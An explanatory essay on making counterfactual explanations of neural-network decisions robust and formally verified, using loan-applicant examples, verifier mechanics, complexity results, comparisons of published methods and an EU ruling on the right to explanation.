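# Robust and verified contrastive explanations in systems of people and neural agents

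## Contrastive explanations, robustness and verification: the background

A contrastive explanation is an account of why one outcome occurred rather than another, or of what could have been different without changing the outcome. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make learned models understandable to people, produce such explanations for neural networks that score loan applications, classify images or control robots. For example, if a bank's network rejects an applicant who earns £50,000, the explanation might be that it would have approved the loan if the applicant earned £55,000.

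Advice like this is of little use if it can easily become wrong. The applicant may end up earning £55,100, or may reapply after the bank has retrained its network, and be rejected again. An explanation is robust if it remains valid under a stated kind of change. Testing can show this only for the changes tested, whereas formal verification can prove it for all changes of that kind, within stated limits.

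### The implied "rather than"

People seldom want to know every cause of an event. The philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Both can be right because they are answering different questions. The peasant wonders why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the official wonders why it struck India rather than other countries. Writers on the subject call the event that happened the fact, P, and the alternative the foil, Q.

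Lipton picks out the explanatory cause with his difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P together with "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q" (quoted in Miller 2018, *Contrastive Explanation*). Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. The corresponding event would be Jones having syphilis, so Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones did not have it too. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed the looser test of citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lipton objects that Smith's syphilis passes this test even if Jones was also infected, since Smith's infection could never have caused Jones's paresis. The looser reading persists in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of trained agents. It restates the condition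 as a cause present in the history of P and absent from that of Q, without mentioning a corresponding event.

The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this work into AI. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and put contrast first among the findings that AI researchers had overlooked. In practice, contrastive explanations are shorter. If an image classifier labels a picture "crow" and someone asks why, a list of beak, feathers, wings and feet is accurate but useless to a person who wonders why the label is not "magpie", because magpies have all of those. Pointing out that a magpie has white colouring answers the question in a few words. However, people often leave the foil, here "magpie", unspoken. Miller, following Lipton, notes that using plain "not-P" as the foil does not help, because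 explaining why P rather than not-P means listing all the causes of P.

A lender that only approves or refuses seems to face this problem, since its only possible foil, approval, is the negation of refusal. Counterfactual explanations avoid it by choosing one particular application that the lender would have approved, usually a close one, and pointing to the differences. Lipton argues that people would ideally compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. Nobody can observe that world, so in Lipton's example Jones has to stand in for a healthy Smith. Counterfactual explanations of a neural network can make the ideal comparison, because the network can run again on an altered application.

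### Counterfactual and semifactual explanations

The running example comes from *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues. An applicant with an income of £50,000 asks for a £10,000 loan over 35 months, and the model refuses. The application is an input x, a list of these three numbers, and the model is a function M, so M(x) is "refuse".

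A counterfactual explanation is a changed input x′, usually close to x, for which the decision would have been different. For example, the model would approve the application if the applicant's income were £55,000 and everything else stayed the same. A semifactual explanation is a changed input for which the decision would have stayed the same. If the model would also refuse a request for £9,000, the applicant can be told that "even if you had asked for £9,000, the answer would have been no". Either explanation is valid if the model gives x′ the stated decision. When the applicant treats the counterfactual as a plan, the actions it requires are called recourse.

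The standard way to find a counterfactual is to solve

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to M(x′) ≠ M(x).

The cost function represents the applicant's effort. One common choice divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread in the data, and adds up the results. Without such scaling, a change of one month would count the same as a change of one pound. The measure is convenient but a poor guide to how hard it is for a particular person to earn another £5,000.

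Solving the problem exactly is feasible only for some kinds of model. For models with usable gradients, most methods drop the hard constraint and solve a relaxed version:

minimise loss(M(x′), y′) + λ · cost(x, x′).

Here y′ is the desired decision, M outputs a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and the loss shrinks as that score moves towards y′. The number λ sets the weight of the distance term relative to the loss. If λ is too large, the search stays close to x and may stop before the decision has changed, so the relaxed form does not guarantee validity. The same method would not be useful for semifactuals, because the closest input that keeps the decision is x itself.

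The smallest valid change to an input only just crosses the model's decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal, so explanations that minimise the change are easily pushed back across it. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that popular methods can return explanations indistinguishable from adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, meaningless alterations that fool a network.

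### People and neural agents

Leofante and Lomuscio (2023), in *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems*, consider these explanations in human-neural multi-agent systems, where people and neural agents interact and communicate in pursuit of common goals. They define a neural agent as an agent governed by a neural network trained on data.

The simplest such system has two members, as in Leofante and Lomuscio's credit-scoring case study, which involves one applicant and one credit network. The network sends a refusal and an explanation, and the applicant responds with a changed application. The term "common goals" fits this pair only loosely, since the applicant wants a loan and the lender wants repayment, but both want advice that works. Leofante and Lomuscio argue that an explanation which fails after a slight change is probably an artefact of the network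 and tells the person little about how it classifies, and that such failures erode trust. The claim about trust is plausible but thinly supported. Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on the effects of fragile explanations in the studies they surveyed.

### Four kinds of robustness

Their survey sorts the literature by what changes after the explanation is computed. In the table, δ and k are fixed numbers, and double bars denote the size of a difference.

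| Robustness to | Formal statement | How it fails for a loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy execution | M(x′ + σ) = M(x′) for every deviation σ with ‖σ‖ ≤ δ | The advice is to earn £55,000. The applicant earns £55,100 and the lender refuses. |
| Model change | M′(x′) = M(x′) for every model M′ whose parameters differ from those of M by at most δ | The applicant reaches £55,000, but the lender has retrained its model in the meantime and refuses. |
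| Model multiplicity | Mᵢ(x′) ≠ agg(x) for every model Mᵢ in a chosen group, where agg(x) is the combined decision of all the models on x | The lender has several equally accurate models. The applicant follows the advice, and one of them still refuses. |
| Input change | If M(x₁) = M(x₂) and ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ, then ‖x₁′ − x₂′‖ ≤ k · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ | Two nearly identical applicants receive very different advice. |

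The statements are simplified. For example, some researchers draw the deviation σ from a probability distribution, and others let a model's parameters change by any amount as long as the model behaves much the same near the applicant.

Research has covered the four kinds of robustness unevenly. Of the 35 methods that Jiang and colleagues tabulate, 18 deal with model change, nine with noisy execution, five with input change and three with multiplicity. A method for one kind cannot be assumed to cover another, because work they cite shows that robustness to model change and robustness to noisy execution are generally independent, at least for linear models. Robustness is also usually said to require larger changes from the applicant, because it pushes x′ further past the decision boundary. This is less certain for neural networks, and in one comparison several robust methods often found counterfactuals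 that required smaller changes than those from non-robust methods.

Noisy execution, model change and multiplicity all concern whether one person's explanation stays valid. Input change concerns whether similar people get similar explanations. They can get dissimilar ones even when each explanation is valid.

### When similar applicants get different advice

Leofante (2023) illustrates the problem in the lecture slides *Robust Explainable AI* with two loan applicants. The first, a 30-year-old, asks for £15,000 over 24 months and is told that £13,000 would have been approved. The second, identical except for asking for £16,000, is told that the loan would have to be £10,000 over 12 months. Each explanation may be valid, but the two are hard to justify together, and either applicant could reasonably doubt that the explanation has much to do with how the network works.

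The search method is one source of the trouble. Many explainers start at the applicant's data and keep making small changes that improve the relaxed objective until no small change helps. With a neural network, that objective can have many local minima, and two searches that begin close together can settle in different ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a dishonest lender can exploit this.

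Slack and colleagues consider a model owner who wants to favour one group and an auditor who checks for it. The auditor computes counterfactuals for the men and women whom the model has refused, and compares how much each group would have to change, on average, to be approved. If the gap is below a set threshold, the model passes. Slack and colleagues built models that pass this audit and still discriminate. When the owner adds a small, fixed perturbation to a man's data before running the same explainer, it finds that he needs to change far less to be approved. In their loan illustration, the perturbation is half a year of age. On data sets about loans and violent crime, the changes the favoured group needed became between two and 20 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy that might have exposed the manipulation.

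All four explainers they attacked use step-by-step search. They found that starting the search from a randomly shifted point, letting it alter fewer features, or using a smaller model makes the explanations more stable, but none of these protections comes with a guarantee.

Even an honest lender with a perfect search method can give very different advice to nearly identical applicants. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, trace part of this problem to geometry. Suppose a lender refuses every loan term strictly between 20 and 40 months. The best single piece of advice for an applicant who asks for 29.9 months is to shorten the loan to 20, the nearer limit. For one who asks for 30.1 months, it is to extend the loan to 40. The requests differ by 0.2 months and the recommended terms by 20. As the two requests approach the midpoint from opposite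 sides, the ratio of the second difference to the first grows without limit, so no value of k in the table suffices. Leofante and Potyka make the same argument in any number of dimensions, with a ball-shaped region of refusals and two applicants on either side of its centre.

They respond by giving each applicant several explanations. Let d be the distance between two inputs, and let n(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different decision. An exhaustive explainer returns every counterfactual c with d(x, c) ≤ n(x) + ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of one month, both applicants above receive both options, 20 months and 40 months.

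This works in general. Suppose x₁ and x₂ receive the same decision and lie less than ε/2 apart, and let c be a closest counterfactual for x₁. The triangle inequality gives d(x₂, c) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + n(x₁) and n(x₁) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + n(x₂). Together they yield d(x₂, c) ≤ 2 · d(x₁, x₂) + n(x₂), which is less than n(x₂) + ε, so c is on the second applicant's list too. The guarantee covers the closest counterfactuals, but those at the edge of the tolerance can still drop off the list after an arbitrarily small change in the input.

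The full list is usually too long to give to anyone, and with continuous features it can be infinite, so Leofante and Potyka approximate it in four steps. They order the training examples that received the other decision by distance from the applicant, keep the closest, and discard any that lie in nearly the same direction as one already chosen. Finally, they move each remaining example along a straight line towards the applicant, by repeated halving, until it is as close as it can get without its decision changing.

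They compared this method with DiCE, a widely used program for generating varied counterfactuals, by measuring the distance between the set of explanations for an input and the set for a random neighbour. The average distance was 0.21 for their method and 0.33 for DiCE on a diabetes data set, and 0.88 and 1.73 on a data set about the popularity of online news. The results varied a lot between inputs, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.78 for their method. The difference in speed was clearer, with their method taking 0.02 seconds on the diabetes data and DiCE taking 73. Since the neighbours were random and nobody had rigged the networks, the experiment does not show how the method would perform against an owner like the one in Slack and colleagues' scenario. The short list also lacks the proof that came with the exhaustive list.

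### How a verifier works

A proof about a neural network requires a verifier, which takes the network, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in the set. For a counterfactual explanation, the set might be all applications within £100 of the advised income, and the property is that the network approves them. The verifier looks for an input in the set that violates the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample; if it can show that none exists, the property is proved.

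The search is possible because common networks have a simple structure. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The most widely used is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs y = max(0, z): it is "off" and outputs zero when z is negative, and "on" and outputs z otherwise. Weighted sums are linear already. If z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, four linear constraints and one variable a, which must be 0 or 1, capture the ReLU exactly:

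y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The whole network becomes a list of linear constraints plus one on/off choice per unit. A mixed-integer programming solver, a standard tool for problems that combine continuous quantities with such choices, can then search for an input that violates the property.

A toy lender shows the mechanics. Its network looks only at income, t thousand pounds, and computes the score

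s = max(0, t − 50) − 3 · max(0, t − 55),

approving when s is at least 4.9. (No bank would design this, but ordinary training does not rule out such kinks.) At £55,000 the score is 5, so the advice is valid. Now let income deviate by up to £100 either way. The first unit is on throughout that range, which leaves one choice. With the second unit off, t is at most 55 and s = t − 50, which never drops below 4.9. With it on, s = 115 − 2t, which falls to 4.8 at t = 55.1. That is the counterexample: the lender refuses an applicant who earns £55,100. For deviations of up to £40 the lowest score in either case is 4.92, and the advice is proved robust. The largest deviation that passes, £50, is its robustness radius.

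A network with two units has at most four on/off patterns, and one with n units has up to 2ⁿ. Solvers can skip most of these patterns, but they can still be slow in the worst case. Leofante and Lomuscio show that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete, and that deciding whether an explanation is robust to noisy execution is coNP-complete. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of either problem.

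A complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. An incomplete verifier approximates to save time, and may return no answer. The simplest approximation bounds each unit separately. For the toy lender and a deviation of £40, the first unit outputs at least 4.96 and the second at most 0.04, so the score is at least 4.96 − 0.12 = 4.84. This is below the required 4.9, so the check is inconclusive even though the advice is robust. The bound is too low because it combines the first unit's output at an income of £54,960 with the second's at £55,040, and no applicant has both incomes. A proof from a sound incomplete verifier is as good as any other, but failure to find one is only weak evidence that the explanation is not robust.

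In practice, researchers combine these approaches. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify neural agents that have a memory and act over many steps. They use bounds of this general kind together with mixed-integer programming and splitting, which divides a hard case into easier ones.

Completeness is a property of the verifier. Explanations also differ in the kind of guarantee they carry. A deterministic guarantee covers every change in a stated set. A probabilistic guarantee bounds how often the explanation fails, under an assumption about how the changes are distributed. If the toy applicant's income misses the target by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of £30, the lender approves about 95 times in 100. That may be good enough for some applicants, and insisting on certainty can make the advice harder to follow.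 But a probabilistic guarantee is only as sound as its assumption about the noise, and a deterministic guarantee doesn't cover deviations outside its set.

Jiang and colleagues' table lists 35 methods. Nine offer a deterministic guarantee and eight offer a probabilistic one, but one method in each group does so only for linear models. Another method offers some guarantee, also only for linear models, and the remaining 17 offer none.

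## A loan applicant who follows the advice inexactly

A lender's network refuses an applicant, with the explanation that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's salary had been £10,000 higher. The applicant finds a job that pays £12,000 more, assuming that more is better, and the lender refuses again. Leofante describes a case like this in *SAIL (formerly VAS) Group has a paper on robust explanations accepted*, an interview on the website of SAIL Group, a research group at Imperial College London. In a similar case in Leofante's lecture slides, the advice is to borrow £10,000, and the lender turns down a request for £9,900. Both applicants went slightly beyond the advice, in the direction that should have helped.

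A small made-up lender shows how this can happen. Let u be the applicant's salary rise in units of £10,000. The lender computes the score

s(u) = ReLU(u) − 3 · ReLU(u − 1.1) + 4 · ReLU(u − 1.5)

and approves the loan when s(u) is at least 1. Up to a rise of £11,000 the score is simply u, so it reaches 1 at £10,000. Between £11,000 and £15,000 the second term pulls it down, to 3.3 − 2u, and it drops below 1 just after £11,500. Beyond £15,000 the third term turns it upwards again, to 2u − 2.7, and it is back at 1 at £18,500. The lender therefore approves rises of £10,000 to £11,500 and of £18,500 or more, and refuses all others. A rise of £12,000 scores 0.9.

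### How much deviation an explanation tolerates

Leofante and Lomuscio studied such failures on HELOC, a data set of real credit applications that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. Their definition applies to a network f with two possible decisions. An explanation x is robust to noisy execution up to magnitude δ if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any one feature. The inputs that satisfy the condition form a box centred on x, so all features may deviate at once, each by up to δ in either direction. The definition also covers semifactual explanations, which Leofante and Lomuscio use in a second experiment, on traffic signs.

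The smallest salary rise that gets the made-up lender's approval is £10,000, but advice to aim for exactly that has a robustness radius of zero, because a salary one pound short fails. Aiming for a rise of £10,750, the middle of the first approved stretch, gives a radius of £750. An applicant who wants to be safe against deviations of £2,000 either way needs an approved stretch at least £4,000 wide, and the first is only £1,500 wide. The smallest rise with that tolerance is £20,500, just over twice the original.

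With several features, a single δ makes sense only after the lender has put them on a common scale. If salaries from zero to £200,000 and loan terms from zero to 60 months both become numbers between 0 and 1, a δ of 0.05 allows a deviation of £10,000 in salary and three months in the term. The choice of scale therefore determines how much error each feature may have for a given δ.

### Why the questions are hard to answer

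A program needs an explanation before it can measure the explanation's robustness, and deciding whether one exists is already NP-complete. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semi-factual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2025) informally describes a yes-or-no problem as being in NP if there is an efficient way to prove a "yes" answer whenever it is correct. Here the proof is a changed application that the network approves, which is slow to find but which anyone with the network can check by running it.

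The problem is also at least as hard as any other in NP. Leofante's slides derive this from an earlier result that checking local robustness is hard for ReLU networks. A decision on x is locally robust if every input within a given distance of x receives the same decision, so a counterfactual exists within that distance exactly when the applicant's refusal is not locally robust.

Checking whether a given explanation is robust is coNP-complete. The class coNP consists of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and here one failing deviation proves that the explanation is not robust. No single input can prove that it is robust, because the claim concerns every point in the box.

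Finding a robust explanation combines both difficulties. The question is whether there exists an x′ within the applicant's reach such that, for all x″ in the box around x′, the network approves x″. Someone who guessed the right x′ would still have to prove that it is robust, which is the coNP-complete problem again. Questions of this "exists, for all" form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which many researchers believe to be larger than NP. Membership in Σ₂ᵖ only limits how hard the problem can be, so it does not prove that finding a robust explanation is harder than finding any explanation. Artelt and colleagues survey the known results and find that most concern plain counterfactuals, and that it is not known how robustness to model change affects complexity.

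A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a monotonic model, whose score never falls when a feature moves in its favourable direction. The lowest score in the box is then always at the corner where every feature falls short by δ, so running the model once there shows whether the advice is robust. Artelt and colleagues list monotonic models among the few for which computing counterfactuals is easy. A monotonic model would also have no gap between £11,500 and £18,500, so nobody could lose a loan by earning too much. However, some features have no obvious favourable direction. For example, a few open credit accounts may show experience, while many may show strain.

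### Checking explanations from another method

Leofante and Lomuscio's first algorithm tests explanations produced by another program. They applied it to the Contrastive Explanation Method, a popular program that uses gradients to search for counterfactuals and semifactuals. For each explanation x, the user picks a tolerance δ. The algorithm then uses a complete verifier to try to prove that the network gives every input in the box around x the same decision as x. A proof certifies that the explanation stays valid under every deviation in the box. Otherwise the verifier returns a counterexample. If the made-up lender advises a rise of £10,000 and the tolerance is £500, the counterexample might be a rise of £9,800.

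In the HELOC experiment, the explanations were robust when δ was small, but fewer passed the check as δ grew. Leofante and Lomuscio conclude that most of the method's explanations are not robust, which they consider understandable because the method was not designed with robustness in mind. Applicants cannot tell a fragile explanation from a robust one unless someone runs the check.

The algorithm used two existing verifiers, Venus and VeriNet, as black boxes, and any other complete verifier could replace them. A lender could therefore add the check without changing its current explanation software. An applicant could not run the check alone, because the verifier needs the network's weights.

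### Measuring the largest safe deviation

The second algorithm generates its own counterfactuals, which Leofante and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust explanations for human-neural multi-agent systems with formal verification*, call explanations "equipped with formal robustness certificates". The algorithm first uses the verifier to try to prove that the network refuses every application within a set distance of the original. If the proof succeeds, no counterfactual exists within that distance and the algorithm stops. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the network approves that application, so it is the counterfactual.

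The algorithm then measures the counterfactual's robustness radius by binary search. This works because a smaller box lies inside a larger one, so an explanation that is robust up to some δ is also robust up to every smaller δ. Each query tests the midpoint of the remaining range of possible radii. The search continues above the midpoint if the query returns a proof of robustness, and below it if the query returns a counterexample.

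The table follows the search for the made-up lender, starting from a counterfactual of £20,500 and a possible radius between zero and £10,000.

| Deviation tested | Salary rises in the box | Lowest score | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £15,500 to £25,500 | 0.40 | Counterexample |
| £2,500 | £18,000 to £23,000 | 0.90 | Counterexample |
| £1,250 | £19,250 to £21,750 | 1.15 | Proof |
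| £1,875 | £18,625 to £22,375 | 1.03 | Proof |
| £2,188 | £18,313 to £22,688 | 0.96 | Counterexample |
| £2,031 | £18,469 to £22,531 | 0.99 | Counterexample |
| £1,953 | £18,547 to £22,453 | 1.01 | Proof |

After seven queries, the radius is known to lie between £1,953 and £2,031, and the true value is £2,000. Fourteen queries would narrow this range to less than a pound. If the search starts from the cheapest advice, £10,000, every query finds a counterexample, and seven queries show only that the radius is below £78. The search needs few queries, but each one is a coNP-complete problem and may take a long time on a large network, so the algorithm also stops when it meets a preset termination condition.

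On HELOC, the counterfactuals generated in this way had small radii on average. This is unsurprising, because the verifier looks for any approved application, not specifically one deep inside the approved region, and the binary search measures the radius without enlarging it. Leofante and Lomuscio suggest that regulators and users could filter explanations by radius, keeping those that tolerate larger deviations. This is useful if the lender generates many candidates. For an applicant with one fragile explanation, the certificate is mainly a warning that a small deviation could lead to rejection.

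A third experiment added actionability, the requirement that advice change only what a person can change. The user marks features such as education as mutable and features such as ethnicity as fixed, and the algorithm searches only over the mutable ones. Leofante and Lomuscio report that it can generate counterfactuals for HELOC that are both actionable and robust up to the measured radius. The restriction can require larger changes or leave no possible advice, because it removes some of the routes to approval. The definition of robustness lets every feature deviate, but a lender could justify checking a smaller box that holds the fixed features constant, because an applicant's ethnicity will not change while they follow the advice.

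### What tolerance costs

For the made-up lender, the smallest rise in earnings that can be recommended with a tolerance of up to £750 is £10,000 plus the tolerance. Beyond £750, the first approved stretch is too narrow, and the smallest rise becomes £18,500 plus the tolerance. An applicant who wants £751 of tolerance instead of £750 must therefore earn an extra £8,501. With a neural network, a small increase in tolerance can make the recommended rise jump like this, and an applicant who sees only one recommendation cannot tell that a slightly smaller tolerance would require a much smaller rise.

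Finding the cheapest advice with a required radius is the "exists, for all" problem. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) addresses it iteratively. Robust optimisation looks for decisions that hold up under every disturbance in a given set, often by alternating between two simpler problems. Here, one solver finds the cheapest advice that works under every deviation on a short list. Another looks for a deviation that makes this advice fail and adds it to the list. For the made-up lender and a tolerance of £2,000, the list starts empty and the first solver proposes £10,000. The second finds that this advice fails if the applicant falls £2,000 short. The cheapest advice that works despite this shortfall is £20,500. No deviation within the tolerance makes it fail, so the procedure ends after two rounds. The paper proves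 that the method converges for decision trees, groups of trees and neural networks.

They also give the applicant the whole region of valid inputs instead of one point. This can help more than a larger radius, because many deviations are choices. The applicant who took a £12,000 rise, for example, did so because more seemed safer. If the lender had said that it approves rises between £10,000 and £11,500, the applicant could have avoided the mistake without earning another £8,500. A region helps less when the applicant cannot control the deviation, such as when a worker's bonus depends on the employer's profits.

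Advice that withstands the worst deviation in a box can also require larger changes than an applicant wants to make. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the applicant choose an acceptable chance of failure. It defines the invalidation rate of advice x′ as the average of h(x′) − h(x′ + ε), where h is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal and ε is random noise. For valid advice, this is the probability that the lender refuses the applicant after an inexact attempt. The paper's program, PROBE, searches for advice that requires small changes and has an invalidation rate no higher than the applicant's chosen limit, r.

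For a linear model, the trade-off between cost and robustness has a simple formula. Let D be the applicant's distance from the decision boundary, and suppose that the noise in each feature is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the advice leads straight towards the boundary, its length must be

D + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r),

where Φ⁻¹(1 − r) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability r. Advice exactly on the boundary fails half the time. Reducing the failure rate to 5% costs an extra 1.64σ, and reducing it to 0.1% costs 3.09σ. No finite amount reaches zero, because normal noise has no upper limit.

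A box bounds the deviation in each feature, but tolerating every deviation in the box can require the applicant to go far past the decision boundary when there are many features. For a linear model with n equally important features, tolerating a deviation of up to δ in each requires going √n · δ past the boundary, or 4δ with 16 features. The margin is this large because it has to cover the case in which all 16 features fall short together, even though independent errors mostly cancel out.

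The invalidation rate has no simple formula for neural networks, so PROBE approximates the network near x′ by a linear model. This can give the wrong rate for the made-up lender. Suppose the applicant's rise misses its target by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of £1,000. For advice of £10,750, the approximation gives an invalidation rate of 23%, because it includes the nearby lower limit at £10,000 but not the upper limit at £11,500. The true rate is 45%. For advice of £20,500, the approximate and true rates are both 2%. The approximation did better in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, where the measured rates were at or below the 35% they had specified.

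Those experiments used networks with 50 hidden units and three data sets: Adult (census records labelled by income), COMPAS (criminal defendants) and Give Me Some Credit (borrowers). The table compares PROBE with the standard search for a close counterfactual and with ROAR, an earlier method that guards against worst-case changes in the model. Cost is the sum of the changes in all features, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1.

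| Data set | Method | People for whom the exact advice works | Invalidation rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Standard search | 100% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Adult | PROBE | 99% | 35% | 1.43 |
| Adult | ROAR | 94% | 0% | 19.8 |
| COMPAS | Standard search | 100% | 46% | 0.20 |
| COMPAS | PROBE | 100% | 33% | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | ROAR | 97% | 1% | 6.41 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Standard search | 100% | 43% | 0.26 |
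| Give Me Some Credit | PROBE | 100% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Give Me Some Credit | ROAR | 6% | 30% | 0.67 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe PROBE as more robust than the worst-case methods while asking for smaller changes. The figures support the claim about smaller changes, but on Adult and COMPAS, ROAR's advice almost never failed, while PROBE's failed about a third of the time. On Adult, reducing the failure rate from 50% to 35% with PROBE required almost five times as much change. The noise was also severe, with a standard deviation of a tenth of each feature's range, and it affected every feature, including those the person was supposed to leave alone. On COMPAS, the standard advice asked for a total change of only 0.20, so the errors were often as large as the recommended change.

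### Aiming for confidence, or taking a single step

Two papers from 2026 choose the advice differently. In *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) let the user state how confident the model should be in the new decision, for example 85%, and look for the smallest change that reaches this figure. They argue that more confident advice lies deeper in the approved region and is robust "by construction". This is often true, but the made-up lender is a counterexample. If the lender's score is taken as the measure of confidence, a rise of £11,000 gives more confidence (1.1) than a rise of £10,750 (1.075). Yet the larger rise is closer to the upper limit and tolerates a deviation of only £500, instead of £750.

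Their evidence comes from tests rather than a proof. They took ten cases from each of four small data sets, none about credit, and counted how many of 50 slightly perturbed copies of each kept the desired decision. With a target of 85%, every copy did so on three data sets. On the fourth, a set of flower measurements, 92.5% did, compared with 97% for the standard search. Even if all 50 copies of one person's advice pass, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. The comparison with the standard search is also uneven, because that search was run on a different model with its own decision boundary.

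Yueksel (2026), in *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse*, analyses a rule for giving advice that needs almost no computation. It recommends the step that would just reach approval if the score kept rising as steeply as it does at the applicant's current position. The step reaches approval if the score bends upwards along the path, and usually falls short if it bends downwards. Across 80 small networks, the share of people for whom the step worked had a correlation of 0.985 with the share whose paths bent upwards.

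A common remedy for falling short is to lengthen every step by a fixed percentage. For the made-up lender, the basic step is exactly £10,000. Lengthening it by 20% gives £12,000, which the lender refuses because the path has entered the approved region and left it again. Yueksel allows for this possibility by distinguishing paths that reach the boundary from recommendations that end in approval. Where it is practical for the lender to evaluate the score at many points along the path, Yueksel recommends doing so to find the first crossing. But the first crossing is at £10,000, which is the advice for a radius of zero. Yueksel treats any distance beyond the boundary as unnecessary, but an applicant who may fall short needs some of it as a margin.

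### What people do with advice

All this work assumes that people follow advice inexactly. Leofante and Lomuscio write that several studies have found exact compliance to be rare in practice, and they cite two. One, by Pawelczyk and colleagues, simulates the deviations with random numbers, and cites the other for the claim that real people deviate. That other study is *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020).

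For that study, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app offered money for a particular behaviour, such as three shillings for each text message sent. In other weeks it paid participants if a model predicted from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. The researchers wanted to learn how easily people can change the behaviours that a lender's model uses, and to build models that stay accurate when people do so. The rewards set no exact target, so the experiment could not measure how far people miss one.

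The premise is still plausible. Employers rarely offer exactly the rise that an explanation recommends, and Pawelczyk and colleagues give the example of someone who needs another $500 and gets $505 or $499.95. But there are no measurements of how large the deviations are, which features they occur in or how often people overshoot. A lender that certifies its advice for deviations of up to £500 is therefore guessing that £500 is enough. The Kenyan data suggest that one figure would not suit everyone. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that people at the 90th percentile of ability to change their recorded behaviour found it 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. A study that gave rejected applicants real advice and recorded what they had done six months later would do more to answer these questions than another verifier could.

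### When a box is the wrong shape

Even with good data on deviations, a box with equal sides would fit few applicants. *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2023) gives each feature its own range, which may extend further in one direction than the other. A patient's blood pressure, for example, might rise more than it is likely to fall. A verifier can handle such a box as easily as one with equal sides.

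Virgolin and Fracaros also consider how much more an applicant would have to change to recover from a failure, which a robustness radius does not measure. Suppose that salaries can only go up. An applicant to the made-up lender who gets a rise of £9,900 needs another £100. One who gets £12,000 needs another £6,500 to reach the second approved stretch. Both have missed the safe range by a small amount, but the first can correct the mistake within weeks, while the second may never do so.

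Correlated features are a more serious difficulty. Virgolin and Fracaros assume that features vary independently, though they acknowledge that this is rarely quite true. Suppose a network's inputs include an applicant's savings and credit-card debt. The lender advises the applicant to repay £2,000 of the debt and certifies the advice for deviations of up to £500 in each feature. If the applicant repays the debt out of savings, the savings fall by £2,000, which exceeds the £500 limit. The certificate then doesn't cover the new application, although the applicant did exactly what the lender asked.

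The box can also be too large. If one feature is the size of the loan and another is the monthly repayment, many combinations in the box are impossible, and the verifier may reject good advice because of an application that nobody could submit. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming can exclude these combinations, because it accepts any set of inputs that linear constraints describe. But someone still has to know how the features change together, which was hard to estimate in the Kenyan experiment. Paying people for outgoing missed calls seemed to increase the texts they sent as well, but the estimate was uncertain. Björkegren and colleagues set all such cross-effects to zero when they fitted their model, because the data were too noisy.

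A box is unsuitable for categorical features. A network might represent housing as three numbers, with (1, 0, 0) for an owner, (0, 1, 0) for a tenant and (0, 0, 1) for someone living with family. A certificate for a box with δ = 0.2 around "owner" covers meaningless inputs such as (0.8, 0.2, 0) but not "tenant", which the applicant could actually become. Virgolin and Fracaros instead list the categories that a person might realistically end up in. A verifier can check each in turn, though the number of combinations multiplies when there are several such features.

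### What the law asks of the lender

People in the European Union have a legal right to some explanation of automated decisions about them. Case C-203/22 began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the assessment had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in the data would have led to a different result.

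This comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation, so such explanations are a plausible way for lenders to comply. But the Court was concerned with how a past decision came about. The statement that a £10,000 rise would have led to approval is true of the made-up lender and correctly explains the refusal, even though it is poor advice. The ruling does not require a lender to check whether the variation it describes would still lead to approval if the applicant departed from it slightly, or to warn the applicant if it would not.

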